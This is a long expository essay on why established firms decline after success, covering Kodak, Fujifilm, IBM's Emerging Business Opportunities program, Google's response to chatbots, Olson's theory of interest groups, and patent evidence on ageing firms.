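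The managers' beliefs fixed some of Polaroid's decisions before it began to search, as the simplified maps do for firms in Gavetti and Levinthal's simulation. Polaroid's engineers explored sensors, printers and software, but the company hardly explored other ways of earning money. More research could not correct this mistake, because the experiments tested the technology and not the business model. This was not a competency trap, since Polaroid had plenty of practice with the superior technology.

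A study of one company cannot show that different beliefs would have saved it. Many firms that sold digital cameras made little money from them, so an earlier launch might only have brought earlier losses. The managers were also not entirely wrong about prints. Fujifilm introduced its Instax instant cameras in 1998 and has since sold tens of millions of them.

### Kodak saw the change coming

Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) notes that most accounts blame the company's later failure on inertia and say it underestimated how likely technological change was. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, disagrees. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016), he writes that senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital pictures were replacing film. He says they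 avoided discussing film's decline in public because they feared that retailers would give Kodak's film less shelf space, and that outsiders mistook their silence for ignorance.

In this account, Kodak struggled because digital photography offered it no business comparable to film. Color film was extremely hard to make. Kodak coated rolls of plastic 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals while they moved at 300 feet per minute, then cut and packed the film in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. A digital camera consists largely of standard electronic parts that any good engineer can buy and assemble. Hundreds of firms entered the market, and margins fell.

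Kodak's research produced important inventions, including a color filter that nearly every digital image sensor now uses. But sensors are semiconductors, and Kodak had no advantage in making those cheaply in large numbers. Sony was better placed because it already made electronics and had started working on sensors early, for its video recorders. Sony later lost its own lead in televisions when standard digital parts made them easy to design.

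The old business was also hard to shrink. Suppose a film factory costs $600 million a year to run regardless of output, and each roll needs $1 of materials and sells for $3. At 600 million rolls a year, the factory earns $600 million. At 300 million, it only breaks even. At 200 million, it would have to charge $4 a roll to break even, and the higher price would push more photographers to digital. Shih calls this a death spiral. He remembers one type of film whose sales for a whole year came to less than one production batch. Film for cinemas covered much of the factory's overhead until cinemas went digital too.

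Shih has an obvious interest in this account, since he was one of the managers usually blamed. But some of what he reports counts against Kodak. Its managers expected to keep the printing business, but did not fully recognize that people with digital cameras would print far fewer pictures. Long-serving managers from the film side also felt entitled to jobs in the digital business or wanted control of its sales channels. Kodak merged the film and digital divisions in 2003, then spent heavily on inkjet printers, competing with established makers such as HP and Canon. It gave up on printers after the bankruptcy.

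The success of Kodak's separate digital division is the strongest evidence against the inertia explanation. The division had none of the film business's equipment or procedures to hold it back, and it won a leading share of the digital camera market. Smartphones then destroyed most of that market. Protecting film sales, the replacement effect that Igami measured in disk drives, cannot explain why Kodak lost a digital business it had already built.

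Kodak's managers already had a fairly good forecast, so an accurate one would have changed little. But the comparison with Seagate has limits, because 3.5-inch drives were a good business for their makers, while few companies earned lasting profits from ordinary digital cameras. Kodak's shareholders may have done best to collect the profits from film for as long as they lasted and accept a much smaller company afterward. If so, Kodak's prospects declined more than its ability to improve did.

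### Fujifilm's other uses for film chemistry

Fujifilm suffered the same collapse in demand. Worldwide sales of color film peaked in 2000 and fell by more than 90 percent over the next ten years. Shigetaka Komori, who led Fujifilm through this period, has said that photographic products brought in about 60 percent of its sales and two-thirds of its profits in 2000. In the year to March 2013, all imaging products, including digital cameras, made up about 13 percent of revenue.

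Fujifilm's engineers listed what the company knew how to do and looked for other markets that needed it. Photographic film has a base of cellulose triacetate, and a thin sheet of the same material protects the polarizers in liquid crystal displays. Fujifilm expanded production of that sheet as flat screens spread. Film also contains collagen, and manufacturers have to keep its colors from oxidizing, so Fujifilm had relevant experience when it moved into skin creams in 2006. It bought a drug maker, Toyama Chemical, in 2008. Fujifilm also closed film factories and cut thousands of jobs.

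Chemistry accounts for only part of Fujifilm's recovery. Nearly half of its revenue in the year to March 2013 came from copiers and other office equipment. These were made by a joint venture with Xerox that dated from 1962 and came under Fujifilm's majority control in 2001. Fujifilm was also fortunate that demand for flat screens grew just as demand for film disappeared.

Shih agrees that Kodak might have done better by applying its skills in organic chemistry and coating to other products, as Fujifilm did. But that would have meant giving up a very profitable consumer brand, and Kodak had once moved in a similar direction and turned back. It bought the drug company Sterling in 1988 for about $5 billion. In 1994 it sold off Sterling and spun off Eastman Chemical, which became a major producer of industrial chemicals and plastics. Investors often praise companies for concentrating on their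 main business in this way.

### Ambidexterity

In 1996 Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly argued that an established firm can exploit its present business and explore new ones at the same time if it keeps the two separate. They called this capacity ambidexterity.

In Tushman and O'Reilly's design, the new business has its own staff, procedures and culture. Its managers do not have to match the old business's profit margins or win approval from the old business's customers. The heads of both units report to the same senior managers, who settle disputes between the units and decide what they should share, such as money, technology or a sales force. Christensen also recommended separate units for disruptive products. Tushman and O'Reilly put more weight on the shared senior managers, because without them the new unit gains little from belonging to a large company.

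O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, compared 35 attempts to launch breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries.

| How the company organized the project | Number of projects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within existing departments | 7 | About a quarter produced real innovations |
| Team drawn from several departments | 9 | None did |
| Separate team without support from the existing management | 4 | None did |
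| Separate unit, joined to the rest at the top | 15 | More than 90 percent reached their goals |

The gap is very large, and the comparison includes failures, which many accounts of ambidexterity omit. But the sample is small, and O'Reilly and Tushman classified the structures and the results when they already had a theory about which structures would work. Companies also decide how to organize each project. If they give separate units and senior attention to the projects they consider most promising, those projects will succeed more often even if the structure adds nothing.

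*Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations and found that separate units helped firms of every size balance exploration and exploitation. This supports the first step of the argument, but a firm can be well balanced and still lose money. Kodak's digital division was a separate unit with a strong market position, but its success did not last.

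### IBM's Emerging Business Opportunities

IBM provides a detailed example of how such a system can work. In September 1999 its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, read in a monthly report that a unit had stopped funding a promising new project to meet its quarterly target. He asked how often this happened. Bruce Harreld, IBM's head of strategy, investigated and found that the company had repeatedly developed technologies that other firms then turned into large businesses. IBM rewarded its managers for short-term results. They paid most attention to existing customers and used market research methods that did not suit markets that barely existed.

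The Emerging Business Opportunities program, which began in 2000, dealt with these problems in five steps:

1. Headquarters chose ideas that involved several IBM divisions and might bring in $1 billion a year within a few years. Early choices included the operating system Linux and computing for the life sciences.
2. An experienced manager took charge of each project. Rod Adkins, for example, left a business with billions of dollars in sales to run one that had almost no staff. John Thompson, IBM's vice chairman, oversaw the whole program until he retired in 2002, when Harreld took over.
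3. Each project stayed inside a division, which paid for at least part of it. Headquarters monitored the money so that the division could not quietly spend it on something else, and it added funds where necessary.
4. Harreld reviewed the projects every month. He judged them at first by milestones, such as whether customers had agreed to try a product, because early profits would have told him little.
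5. Once a project had a clear strategy and growing sales, it moved to the division's normal management. IBM closed projects that failed to develop.

O'Reilly, Harreld and Tushman credit the program with adding $15.2 billion to IBM's revenue between 2000 and 2005, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010). That was an increase of 19 percent, compared with 9 percent from acquisitions. Harreld had run the program that he was helping to evaluate.

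The $15.2 billion figure is also an upper estimate of the program's contribution, because some of the new businesses would have grown without special treatment, and some of their sales probably replaced sales of older IBM products. IBM's total revenue rose only from about $88 billion in 2000 to $91 billion in 2005, partly because the company sold its hard disk and personal computer businesses. The new projects may have prevented a decline.

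The reason the program ended is less clear. It seems to have faded gradually as IBM passed responsibility to the divisions, and Harreld left the company in 2008. By then IBM had begun promising investors specific earnings per share several years ahead, first for 2010 and later for 2015. Such targets encourage managers to cut costs and postpone projects that pay off slowly, the behavior that had angered Gerstner in 1999. The timing makes the targets a plausible cause but does not prove that they were. Starting in 2012, IBM's revenue fell year over year for 22 consecutive quarters, while Amazon built the leading cloud computing business.

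The program relied on senior managers willing to protect small projects from the divisions. A company can therefore lose its ability to explore when a few such managers leave or their priorities change, even if its procedures for exploring worked well.

### Do firms that explore more do better?

Case studies cannot show how common these problems are. Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, followed 279 manufacturing and information technology companies from 1989 to 2004, all of which were in the S&P 500 index of large American companies at the start. They collected 258,513 Reuters news items with a company's name in the headline and counted words that March had used to define exploration, such as "experiment" and "discover", and exploitation, such as "refine" and "efficient". They compared exploration's share of these words with Tobin's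 Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets. Because share prices depend on expected future profits, Tobin's Q can reflect the benefits of exploration before they arrive.

Companies with a moderately high share of exploration had the highest values, and about 80 percent of companies explored less than the best level. In an industry with average research spending, the estimated effect on Tobin's Q was

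0.321x − 0.221x<sup>2</sup>

where x is exploration's share of the counted words. This expression reaches its maximum at x = 0.73. A company that moved from 0.5 to 0.73 would raise its Tobin's Q by only about 0.01 in the first year. If it stayed there, the gain would build up to about 0.07, because 84 percent of any difference carried over from each year to the next.

The effect was much stronger in industries that spend heavily on research and almost absent in those that spend little. The estimated best share of exploration was about 0.73 in both average and research-intensive industries. The study found only weak evidence that companies can explore too much. Raising the share from 0.73 to 1 would lower Tobin's Q by less than 0.02, and the squared term that produces this decline was significant only at the 10 percent level.

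The word count may not measure exploration. Ugur, Belderbos and colleagues (2024), in *The Long March*, applied March's words to news articles about 161 American, European and Japanese companies. Two people independently sorted some of the articles into exploration and exploitation, and agreed on 152. March's words sorted only 49 percent of these correctly. Words beginning with "execut" were misleading in 80 percent of the instances checked, although Uotila and colleagues had excluded "executive" and some other false matches from their own count. In the new sample, the measure based on March's words had no significant relationship with Tobin's Q.

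Ugur and colleagues then built a better list, which included "collaboration" for exploration and "improve" for exploitation. With it, the companies that mixed exploration and exploitation again had the highest values. But the new list classified only 60 percent of the articles correctly, and labeling every article "exploration" would have been correct for 59 percent. Ugur and colleagues also treated the expected relationship with Tobin's Q as one sign that a list was valid, so that relationship is not independent evidence that balance benefits companies.

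Studies of ambidexterity find even weaker effects overall. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (Junni et al., 2013) combined earlier studies and found that the results depended heavily on setting and method. The benefit appeared larger outside manufacturing and when researchers measured a firm's performance by people's opinions of it. Managers who think highly of their firm may rate both its innovation and its results generously, which would create a correlation even if neither affected the other.

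Kerry and DeSimone (2019) report in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* that the average correlation Junni and colleagues found was only 0.06 after statistical corrections, which accounts for less than half a percent of the differences in performance between firms. They argue that the usual methods hide the benefit by trying to separate the effects of exploration and exploitation, which support each other. In 53 samples totaling 11,743 observations, they found that what the two had in common predicted performance better than what was unique to either. That fits their theory, but a well-run or wealthy firm would also tend to do more of both and perform better.

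In a larger review, *Ambidexterity and innovation*, Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025) drew on 330 studies and 1,034 correlations and questioned whether exploration, exploitation or ambidexterity affects performance directly. They found that exploration and exploitation seemed to help by producing innovations, but they did not find the same pattern for ambidexterity.

Established firms also introduce radical innovations more often than the famous cases suggest. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) examined 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Newcomers and small firms introduced most of the early ones, but after the Second World War established and large firms introduced the majority. By then, large companies had built research laboratories that few newcomers could match. Still, a firm can introduce a product without building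 a business on it, as Kodak's digital camera of 1975 shows.

### Calling the survivors ambidextrous

Researchers often classify a firm as ambidextrous because it kept an old business going while building a new one, so a firm that earns the label has already succeeded. Many accounts cite Fujifilm as an example of ambidexterity and Kodak as an example of inertia, although both ran profitable film businesses while investing in digital imaging.

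Suppose 100 companies face a new technology, all set up separate units, and 20 survive for unrelated reasons. Someone who studies only the survivors will find a separate unit in every one and may conclude that the units caused their survival. Studying the 80 failures would correct the error, but failed companies leave fewer records, and researchers interview fewer of their people. Wealth adds to the problem, because a rich company can afford both a separate unit and a few bad years.

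Uotila and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing their companies from the 1989 index, before anyone knew which would prosper. But all 279 were already large and successful by then, so the study cannot show how they got there. To test ambidexterity, researchers would need to record how firms are organized before a new technology arrives and then follow all of them, including the ones that disappear.

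### Google and the chatbot

Google comes closer to such a test, because many commentators predicted its decline before the outcome was known. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network that processes text by working out how strongly each part relates to the others. Nearly all current chatbots use it. Google began using transformers in its search engine in 2019. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but did not release it as a general chatbot.

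OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it drew an audience that Google's own chatbot research had never reached. Google's managers had reasons for holding back. They told staff that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Chatbot answers were also expensive. In early 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, put the likely cost at ten times that of an ordinary search. A direct answer might also give users less reason to click on the advertisements that paid for the search engine, which is another example of the replacement effect.

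Google already had separate units for exploration. DeepMind, a London laboratory it bought in 2014, and Google Brain, its research group in California, were among the strongest in the field, but Google lacked a quick way to turn their work into products. In April 2023 it merged the two laboratories under DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, and in 2024 it moved the team behind its chatbot app into the merged organization. These changes brought research and product development closer together, whereas advice on ambidexterity usually emphasizes keeping new work apart from the existing business. They are consistent with the other half of that advice, which is that senior leadership must link the two closely.

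By late 2026 Google's Gemini was among the strongest publicly available models. Revenue from search had meanwhile kept growing, according to Alphabet's accounts.

| Year | Revenue from Google Search and related services | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | 9% |
| 2023 | $175 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $198 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | $225 billion | 13% |

Alphabet reported in February 2026 that growth had accelerated from 10 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 17 percent in the last. By 2025, Google was placing AI-written answers above many of its search results. Its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that year that searches with these answers earned about as much from advertising as those without them.

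Google has not yet faced what Kodak faced when film sales fell steeply within a few years of digital cameras becoming popular. Some searches have probably moved to chatbots. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time, which he attributed to AI. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. A company's revenue can also rise while its share of people's questions falls, if advertisers pay more for each search or people ask more questions overall.

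Google's scale also helped. Search profits paid for a rapid expansion in computing, and Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $31 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2025. Kodak had also been rich, but most of its skills were in chemistry, while digital photography needed electronics. Google, by contrast, already designed its own AI chips, ran some of the world's largest data centers and employed many of the leading AI researchers. It could also reach billions of people with new products through its browser and Android phones.

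Google already had money and equipment when it fell behind in 2022, so these alone do not explain its recovery. It also had to reorganize its laboratories and accept risks it had previously declined. Its return to the front was therefore a technical renewal, though it took a competitor to prompt it. The commercial evidence so far suggests that the new technology is more an addition to Google's old product than a replacement for it. A harder test would come if people let AI agents choose and buy products for them, because an agent has little reason to look at advertisements.

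## Nations and their interest groups: Olson's theory of economic decline

Kodak's film managers wanted control of its digital sales channels, and an IBM unit stopped funding a promising project to meet its own quarterly target. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that similar conflicts of interest can slow the growth of whole countries. In his theory, known as institutional sclerosis, trade associations, unions and cartels each try to win a larger share of national income for their members, and stable countries accumulate more of these groups over time.

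### Why small groups organize first

Olson built on his earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A tariff on imported wheat helps every wheat farmer, including those who never paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues also barely affect whether the tariff passes, so each farmer is better off letting the others pay.

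The problem grows with the size of the group. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would bring an industry $10 million. If the industry has two equal firms, each would gain $5 million, so either would have reason to pay for the whole campaign. With ten equal firms, one that paid alone would only break even. With a million equal farmers, each would gain $10, so none would have reason to pay for the campaign alone.

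Large groups can still organize if they find what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, notes that many unions made membership a condition of employment, and that American farm organizations deducted their dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives. These incentives take time and skilled leadership to set up, and some groups never manage it. No major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for consumers.

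So most of a country's organized groups represent narrow interests, and they form slowly. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, often called the first modern trade union, was founded in 1851, decades after the Industrial Revolution began.

### Why a narrow group accepts large losses for everyone else

Suppose national income is $1,000 billion and a group's members receive 1 percent of it. The group can lobby for a tariff that transfers $1 billion to its members but makes the country $50 billion poorer. Its members bear only 1 percent of that loss, or $0.5 billion, so they still gain overall. If the group instead spent $1 billion promoting a reform that made the country $50 billion richer, its members would receive only $0.5 billion of the benefit and would lose money.

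| Choice | Net result for a group with 1% of national income | Net result for a group with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $1 billion from a tariff that costs the economy $50 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$24 billion |
| Spend $1 billion on a reform that adds $50 billion to the economy | −$0.5 billion | +$24 billion |

A group with a share s of national income gains from a transfer T that costs the economy L whenever T > sL. Olson (1986) notes in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms* that a group with 1 percent of national income will accept a national loss of up to about 100 times its own gain, while a group with half will accept only about twice its gain.

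If the whole economy consists of 100 such groups, and each obtains a $1 billion transfer that costs the economy $5 billion, the transfers cancel out and national income falls by half. But a group that gave up its own transfer would lose $1 billion and recover only $50 million, so no group has a reason to stop first.

### From lost income to slower growth

A single tariff makes a country poorer, but afterward the economy may grow as fast as before, so one such loss doesn't explain a lasting slowdown. Part of Olson's explanation is that interest groups keep accumulating, and so do the losses they cause.

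These groups also delay new methods. A cartel or union needs its members to agree before it can respond to a change, so it usually decides more slowly than a single firm would. A new machine may alter how many workers an industry needs or allow one firm to undercut the rest, so the group may resist it until the members have negotiated a new arrangement. Groups also keep workers and capital out of the industries they control. If a union wins unusually high wages in a booming industry, employers there hire fewer people, and those who aren't hired have to work where they produce less.

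### Germany, Japan and Britain

If Olson was right, countries should grow fastest when stability follows an upheaval that destroyed their interest groups. Constant upheaval would not help, because it creates new opportunities to seek privileges. Dictatorship and defeat in the Second World War broke up many of the old interest groups in Germany, Italy and Japan, while Britain, which had been stable for far longer, kept its interest groups.

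Postwar growth rates seemed to fit Olson's theory. Japan's economy grew by an average of 10.7 percent a year from 1961 to 1970 and Britain's by 2.8 percent. These are the highest and lowest rates that *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson, 1986) lists for the developed countries of the OECD. *How Rich Countries Die* (Greenspun, 2009), a summary of Olson's book, notes that output per person grew much faster in France and Germany between the 1950s and the 1970s than in the United States, which, like Britain, had long been stable.

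West Germany fits Olson's theory less well after its first years of recovery. Its average growth from 1961 to 1983 was below 3.3 percent, in the same range as Britain's and America's. Olson attributed part of such slowdowns to the return of cartels and unions. But West Germany may also have slowed because it had finished rebuilding and had fewer foreign methods left to copy. Both explanations predict fast growth followed by slower growth, so we can't tell from the timing which is right.

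### Older and younger American states

Olson also compared American states, which share a currency and a federal government. He measured a state's age from the year it joined the Union. For the former Confederate states, he measured from the end of the Civil War, because he thought Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Older states had more labor union members and slower income growth, and states with more union members also grew more slowly.

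These correlations have other possible explanations. Rosser observes in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view* that older states also had older industries. A state with many aging steel mills might have strong unions and slow growth even if the unions did nothing to cause the slowdown. Olson also had to include transport and social conditions in his account of the South.

### What later tests found

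Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 works that tested the theory, including statistical comparisons and country histories. He judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported", and support did not depend systematically on the method or on where the researchers worked. However, only a few of the studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more interest groups. Most tested whether interest groups are associated with slower growth, or related stability directly to growth without measuring the groups.

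Lane and Ersson's test is useful because it addresses the main rival explanation, catch-up growth. Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer ones have already developed. Among OECD countries, those with lower incomes in 1957 grew faster afterward, but starting income explained less than half of the variation in growth rates. They then added an index of how long each country's political institutions had lasted without major disruption. Countries with longer-lasting institutions grew more slowly even after accounting for starting income, and the index predicted growth better than starting income did.

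This is evidence that catch-up does not fully explain the differences in growth, but it does not show that interest groups were responsible. Once Lane and Ersson had accounted for starting income, the share of workers in unions explained little more of the differences, and they were left asking what sclerosis consisted of. Their index also includes a standard measure of when each country modernized, so it may capture other effects of having industrialized early. With only about two dozen countries, it is hard to separate these possibilities. Growth also varied more from year to year within countries than between them, and slowly changing institutions cannot explain that yearly variation.

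The number of interest groups in a country is a poor measure of their power, because a count gives a tiny association the same weight as a powerful one. Zimmermann and Horgos (2008), in *Interest Groups and Economic Performance*, used such a count, taken from Germany's official lobby list from 1973 to 2006. Unger and van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, dispute Olson's assumption that more associations mean more political influence. They drew on several studies, one of which included records of 1,664 Dutch business associations founded between 1880 and 1960. They also argue that even selfish associations need not harm growth, because they can obstruct one another, for instance when carmakers oppose a tariff that steelmakers want.

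The direction of causation is also uncertain. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, points out that groups may multiply because an economy develops, whether or not its politics have been stable. A richer economy has more industries and professions, each of which may form an association. If rich countries also grow more slowly because they have less catching up to do, they will have many groups and slow growth even if the groups do not cause the slow growth.

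Researchers still disagree, even with better measurement. The political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured interest groups in American states more thoroughly than Olson had, and found effects quite different from what he expected. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth*, a reply published by Brace, Cohen and colleagues, two critics argued that Gray and Lowery had used the wrong model of what makes state economies grow.

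In *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, a more recent study of American states, McLaughlin and Wong assume much of Olson's theory to estimate how regulation affects growth. They used each state's age to predict its number of regulatory restrictions, then tested whether states with more predicted restrictions grew more slowly. They estimate that 10 percent more restrictions reduce a typical state's yearly growth by about one-seventh, for example from 2.1 to 1.8 percent.

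That estimate is valid only if a state's age affects growth only through regulation, once the study has controlled for other factors. Olson's theory gives reason to doubt this, because it holds that older societies also have more cartels and stronger unions. If these also slow growth, the estimated effect of regulation will include some of their effect.

In *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, Hager (2020) analyzed the conflicting tests together and suggested that the theory is too broad and complex to test with statistical methods alone. That may be fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute. There is reasonably good evidence that countries with long-undisturbed institutions grew more slowly in the decades after the war, but much weaker evidence that interest groups were the reason.

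### Britain's reforms and broad organizations

Britain, Olson's central example, began to change just as his book appeared. Margaret Thatcher's government, which took office in 1979, privatized state companies and reduced the power of the unions. Rosser argues that this undercut Olson's claim that stable democracies inevitably stagnate, because Britain regained its dynamism without a defeat or a revolution. The case does less damage to Olson's claim that interest groups slow growth. If growth improved because the government had weakened these groups, as his theory would predict, then they had been holding the economy back. But Britain's experience does disprove the idea that only a catastrophe can remove them.

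Olson allowed that very broad organizations may favor growth. A union federation that represents half the economy would reject the tariff in the table above and support the reform. Olson thought this helped explain growth in countries such as Sweden, Norway and Austria, where unions and employers' associations were unusually broad. Lane and Ersson found a weak relationship between more centralized unions and faster growth.

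In 1986 Olson added that the branches of a broad organization tend to pursue their own interests at the expense of the whole. Suppose the car industry has an exceptionally good year. A national union federation would want it to hire more workers at normal wages, but the federation's car workers' branch would want higher wages for its existing members. The branch would get the whole raise and bear only a small part of the cost to other workers. It can also refuse to support candidates for federation leadership who oppose its demands. Olson cites the economist Assar Lindbeck's observation that Sweden's main union federation backed government rescues of shipyards, even though these were not in the interest of Swedish workers as a whole. This suggests that the shipbuilding unions had prevailed inside the federation.

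Olson argues that large political parties are more durable in a two-party system. Carmakers who left a major party to form their own could not win a presidential election, so they have a reason to stay and compromise. A union branch, by contrast, can push up wages in its own industry without a majority.

### Departments as interest groups

A firm has the same weakness as a broad federation. Its owners gain from anything that raises total profit, but its departments have separate budgets and often separate targets. Suppose the head of a film division earns a bonus of 1 percent of the division's profit plus 0.1 percent of the whole company's. Moving engineers to a new digital unit would cut the division's profit by $20 million but raise the company's total profit by $50 million. The manager would lose $200,000 on the first part of the bonus and gain only $50,000 on the second. A bonus based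 on company profit alone would give the manager a reason to support the move.

Managers also care about promotion, the size of their staff and the jobs of longtime colleagues, which often depend on the old activity. They can protect that activity without refusing an order, for example by lending the new unit their weakest engineers or spending its money elsewhere.

Success can make the problem worse. The department that earns most of the profit usually has the largest budget, and its former managers often hold many senior posts. It therefore has the most influence when the firm may need to shrink it, while a new unit has few people to argue for it. Olson saw a similar imbalance in the wider economy, where people who would gain from entering a protected industry are almost never organized.

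A chief executive has more power over a department than a democratic government has over a union, and can close the department or change how its managers are paid. Firms can also limit internal bargaining with a fixed rule. According to the management scholar Robert Burgelman, Intel allocated factory capacity in the early 1980s by the profit each silicon wafer would earn. The rule steadily moved production from memory chips, the company's original business, to more profitable products such as microprocessors, before senior managers decided to leave the memory business in 1985.

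It can be hard to tell whether a manager who defends an old budget is protecting their own position or sincerely believes that the old product is better. If the manager's view changes after a transfer to another division or a change in how the firm calculates bonuses, self-interest probably influenced it.

Unlike a competency trap, this cause of decline requires members with divided interests, whether they are people or AI agents. If everyone in a firm shared equally in its total profit, the film manager's reason to resist would disappear. But the firm could still fall into a competency trap, with every member agreeing to keep the old procedure. An accurate forecast could free the firm from that trap. When interests are divided, however, the forecast might make a threatened department resist sooner by showing its managers how much they stood to lose.

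## What patent and company records show about ageing firms

Ford, Seagate and Kodak are famous because they stumbled after great success, so their histories are a poor guide to how often success leads to decline. Patent records, share prices and company accounts cover thousands of firms, including many little-known ones. Researchers who use these records find that older firms generally keep inventing, but they build more on their own earlier work and have less influence on what others invent.

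### How researchers measure invention

The simplest measure of a firm's inventive output is the number of patents it applies for each year. This count treats a small change to a valve and a new kind of transistor as equal, so researchers also look at how often later patents cite each one. An invention that others build on collects more citations.

Citations to a firm's own earlier patents, called self-citations, indicate how much the firm is building on what it already knows. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, classify a patent as internal if at least half of its citations are self-citations. Benner and Tushman measured exploitation in a similar way. However, a firm may also cite its own patent when it finds a new use for an old invention.

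Stock prices help show what patents are worth. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, in *Market value and patent citations*, compared the patents of American companies with their Tobin's Q, or market value relative to assets. Companies with one more citation per patent were worth about 3 percent more. Self-citations, which come from a company's own later patents, added more value than citations from other firms. In an earlier version of the study, Hall estimated that they added about twice as much. A firm that often cites itself may be profiting from a successful line of research, so self-citation alone is not a sign of trouble.

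### More patents, less influence

Sørensen and Stuart (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, examined semiconductor and biotechnology firms, whose technologies change quickly. They treated age as a continuous variable instead of dividing firms into entrants and incumbents, and they controlled for size. Older firms patented at a higher rate, which Sørensen and Stuart attribute to better routines. But older firms cited their own patents more and refined older areas of technology, and their patents had less influence on later inventions.

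A firm's work might become less influential through senescence or obsolescence, which Coad (2016) distinguishes in *Firm age*. In senescence, accumulated rules and vested interests make a firm work less well whatever happens around it. In obsolescence, a firm may be as efficient as ever, but technology or customers' tastes have changed. Senescence should therefore appear even in stable industries, while obsolescence should be worst where technology changes fastest.

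The available evidence fits obsolescence better. Balasubramanian and Lee (2008), in *Firm age and innovation*, found that the technical quality of listed companies' patents fell with age, and fell more in technologically active fields. They also estimated how much a company's market value rises when it spends 10 percent more on research relative to its size. Each additional year of age reduced that benefit by over 3 percent. If the benefit shrank by 3 percent a year, it would be about 46 percent smaller after 20 years.

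*Technological Obsolescence* (Ma, 2021) measures the problem more directly, by tracking whether inventors still cite the patents in a firm's technology base, defined as every patent the firm has ever cited. If a firm's base received 1,000 citations five years ago and 600 this year, much of what the firm knows is going out of date. Firms with high obsolescence later had lower growth and productivity, and their shares returned 7 percent a year less than those of firms with low obsolescence. Ma attributes the poor returns to forecasts that systematically overestimated these firms' profits, which suggests that even professional analysts were slow to notice the decline.

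### What larger firms invent

Older firms tend to be larger, and size may affect a firm's research even if age does not. Akcigit and Kerr studied size, using records of 23,927 American firms that received at least one patent between 1982 and 1997, along with government surveys of research spending.

| Feature of a firm's research | Correlation with number of employees |
|---|---|
| Share of spending on business areas where it had no revenue yet | −0.16 |
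| Share of spending on production processes, as opposed to products | 0.22 |
| Share of its patent citations that were self-citations | 0.11 |

All three correlations point toward refinement, but even the strongest accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation between firms. Large firms also have more patents of their own to cite, so they would cite themselves more often even by chance. Akcigit and Kerr therefore simulated how many self-citations each firm would make by chance, given the technologies and years of the patents it cited, and found that larger firms were still more likely to exceed the expected range.

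The difference in quality was also modest. About 10 percent of the average firm's patents were among the most-cited tenth in their field and year. An increase from 17 to 370 employees, which covers the middle half of the sample, lowered that share by about 1.1 percentage points.

Larger firms had far fewer patents per employee, but the sample exaggerates the difference because it includes only firms that applied for a patent in every five-year period when they were operating. This leaves out three-person firms with no patents, but a three-person firm with one patent has a third of a patent per employee. A firm with 38,000 employees would need more than 12,000 patents to match that. Clancy's *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* reviews several other kinds of evidence and concludes that larger firms also get fewer inventions for each dollar they spend on research.

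Large firms may make smaller improvements on average because they can profit from ones that small firms would ignore, not because they are worse at research. An improvement that saves $1 per unit is worth $1,000 a year to a firm that makes 1,000 units a year, and $1 million to one that makes a million. Akcigit and Kerr likewise explain the pattern by firms' choices about what to research, without assuming that small firms have abilities that large ones lack.

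How a firm is managed may also matter. *Fingerprints of the Visible Hand* reports that American states with larger firms have a higher share of self-citations, and that hierarchical management contributes to this independently of firm size. But a comparison of states cannot show which firms were responsible.

### Inventors who join large incumbents

*Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) links patents to employment records to follow about 760,000 American inventors as they change employers. The data cover 3.6 million patents granted between 2000 and 2016, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Arrow Replacement Effect and the Dynamics of US Inventors* (2023). The paper defines incumbents as firms more than 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and young firms as those no more than five years old.

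Inventors who joined an incumbent earned 12.6 percent more than those who joined a young firm, but their innovative output was 6 to 11 percent lower. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* reports that the share of inventors working for incumbents has grown since 2000.

Akcigit and Goldschlag explain the result with a version of the replacement effect. If an inventor has an idea that would make an incumbent's product obsolete, the incumbent may pay well to hire the inventor and then not use the idea.

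Other explanations are possible. Large companies may make their best offers to inventors who have just had an exceptionally productive period, and output usually falls after such a period wherever the inventor works. Some inventors may move because they want steadier work. Comparing inventors who joined incumbents with those who joined young firms helps only if the two groups were otherwise similar. Because an incumbent is by definition both old and large, the result cannot show whether age or size matters more.

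### Why market value falls relative to assets

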